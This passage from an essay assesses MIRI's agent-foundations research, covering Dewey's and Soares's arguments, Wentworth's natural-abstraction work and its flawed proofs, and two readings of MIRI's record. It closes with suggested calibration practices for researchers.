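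In 2017, Dewey gave about a 20 per cent chance that work of this kind would significantly help researchers build aligned AI, if it matured and little other alignment research existed. He halved this figure because other approaches, especially training AI to reason in ways that people endorse, might leave this work little to add. He was also doubtful because he knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a working AI system.

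Dewey also counted the shortage of supporters among AI researchers against the work, though he knew that such evidence can mislead. He thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. Soares replied that small early design choices can do lasting damage. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this still causes security flaws. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Rice and Manheim (2022) still called this work one of the most controversial approaches to AI safety.

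### Good intuitions and weak proofs

Soares also assessed John Wentworth's research taste when he reviewed Wentworth's earlier work on natural abstractions. He shared Wentworth's hope of finding concepts that any capable mind would use, and questioned him about it at length.

Wentworth claimed that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, because markets sometimes pass up certain gains. Soares illustrated the claim with two traders, Alice and Bob. A stranger offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, then another in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1. If every trader must approve each deal, the market refuses both, although accepting both would leave each trader $2 richer. Soares answered that capable traders would accept both deals and even out the gains and losses between themselves.

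He found similar problems in the mathematics. One theorem applied only to infinitely many variables, and another assumed the existence of the compact summaries that Wentworth needed to explain. He was still enthusiastic about the research direction because he thought learning not to overstate results was easier than acquiring good intuitions. Later events fit both judgements. Wentworth and Lorell's resampling proof failed, but the larger conjecture it was meant to support, which covers observations with finitely many values, was true. Eisenstat has since developed his own theory of concepts. According to *Condensation*, its goals and methods resemble those of Wentworth's theory.

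### Whether the obstacles carry over

One of Open Philanthropy's advisers summarised MIRI's position as the belief that whatever prevents a logical reasoner from finding proofs will also hinder practical reasoners. Soares said this did not quite capture his thinking. He expected that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and he agreed that principled probabilistic reasoners would probably not have the same difficulty trusting themselves, since people mostly manage to do so. But he argued that heuristics probably won't work well if they approximate a method that doesn't work, and that self-reference can cause trouble outside logic too.

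As both sides expected, today's leading AI systems, which are trained neural networks, do not choose actions by searching for proofs. This alone does not test Soares's argument. Testing it would require finding a practical system that makes an error the idealised theory predicts, such as rejecting a good action for the reason in Troll Bridge, and ruling out simpler explanations. A commenter who defended Troll Bridge did not claim that such cases would be common, but valued the problem as a check on theories of counterfactuals.

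Soares also thought it would be easier than the advisers expected for basic research to change what kind of transformative AI arrived first. So far, such research has not moved the field away from deep learning.

### Two readings of the same record

The best evidence for trusting these researchers' sense of what matters predates most of the conjectures. Open Philanthropy credits MIRI with writing in depth about the value alignment problem (how to give AI the goals people intend) as early as 2001, when very few others did. By 2017 academic researchers were publishing on value specification and corrigibility, two other topics that MIRI had promoted. MIRI's researchers also saw promise in logical uncertainty when most computer scientists were not working on it, and found a result there that impressed a leading outsider. They published their failures, several of which led to better questions.

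A sceptic can reply that early warnings about AI do not show that Löb's theorem was the right tool for making it safe. The researchers resolved none of their broader hopes, and they made the most progress on logical uncertainty, where success is relatively easy to define. Capable mathematicians who drifted towards whatever they could prove would have left much the same record, whether or not their subject mattered for safety. For the mathematical work, this reading fits the evidence better. The best evidence against it would be a case where someone used one of the results to build or check a real AI system and could not have done as well without it.

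### Practices worth adopting

An author can write down a probability when first stating a claim, and again after searching for counterexamples. Even a record of 20 resolved predictions would be informative, but none of the authors here has one. Someone who is right about 70 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least 11 of 20 independent predictions right, while someone who is right a third of the time has a 4 per cent chance.

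The author should also name someone else who has agreed to try to refute the claim, since outsiders found most of the errors in this record. A small concrete case, like Soares's two traders, makes a vague claim easier to attack.

Before the search starts, the author can write down, in one sentence each, what they would do next if the claim were true and if it were false. If the sentences are the same, the question may not be worth much effort. For claims about safety, the author can add who would use the result, for which system, and by what date.
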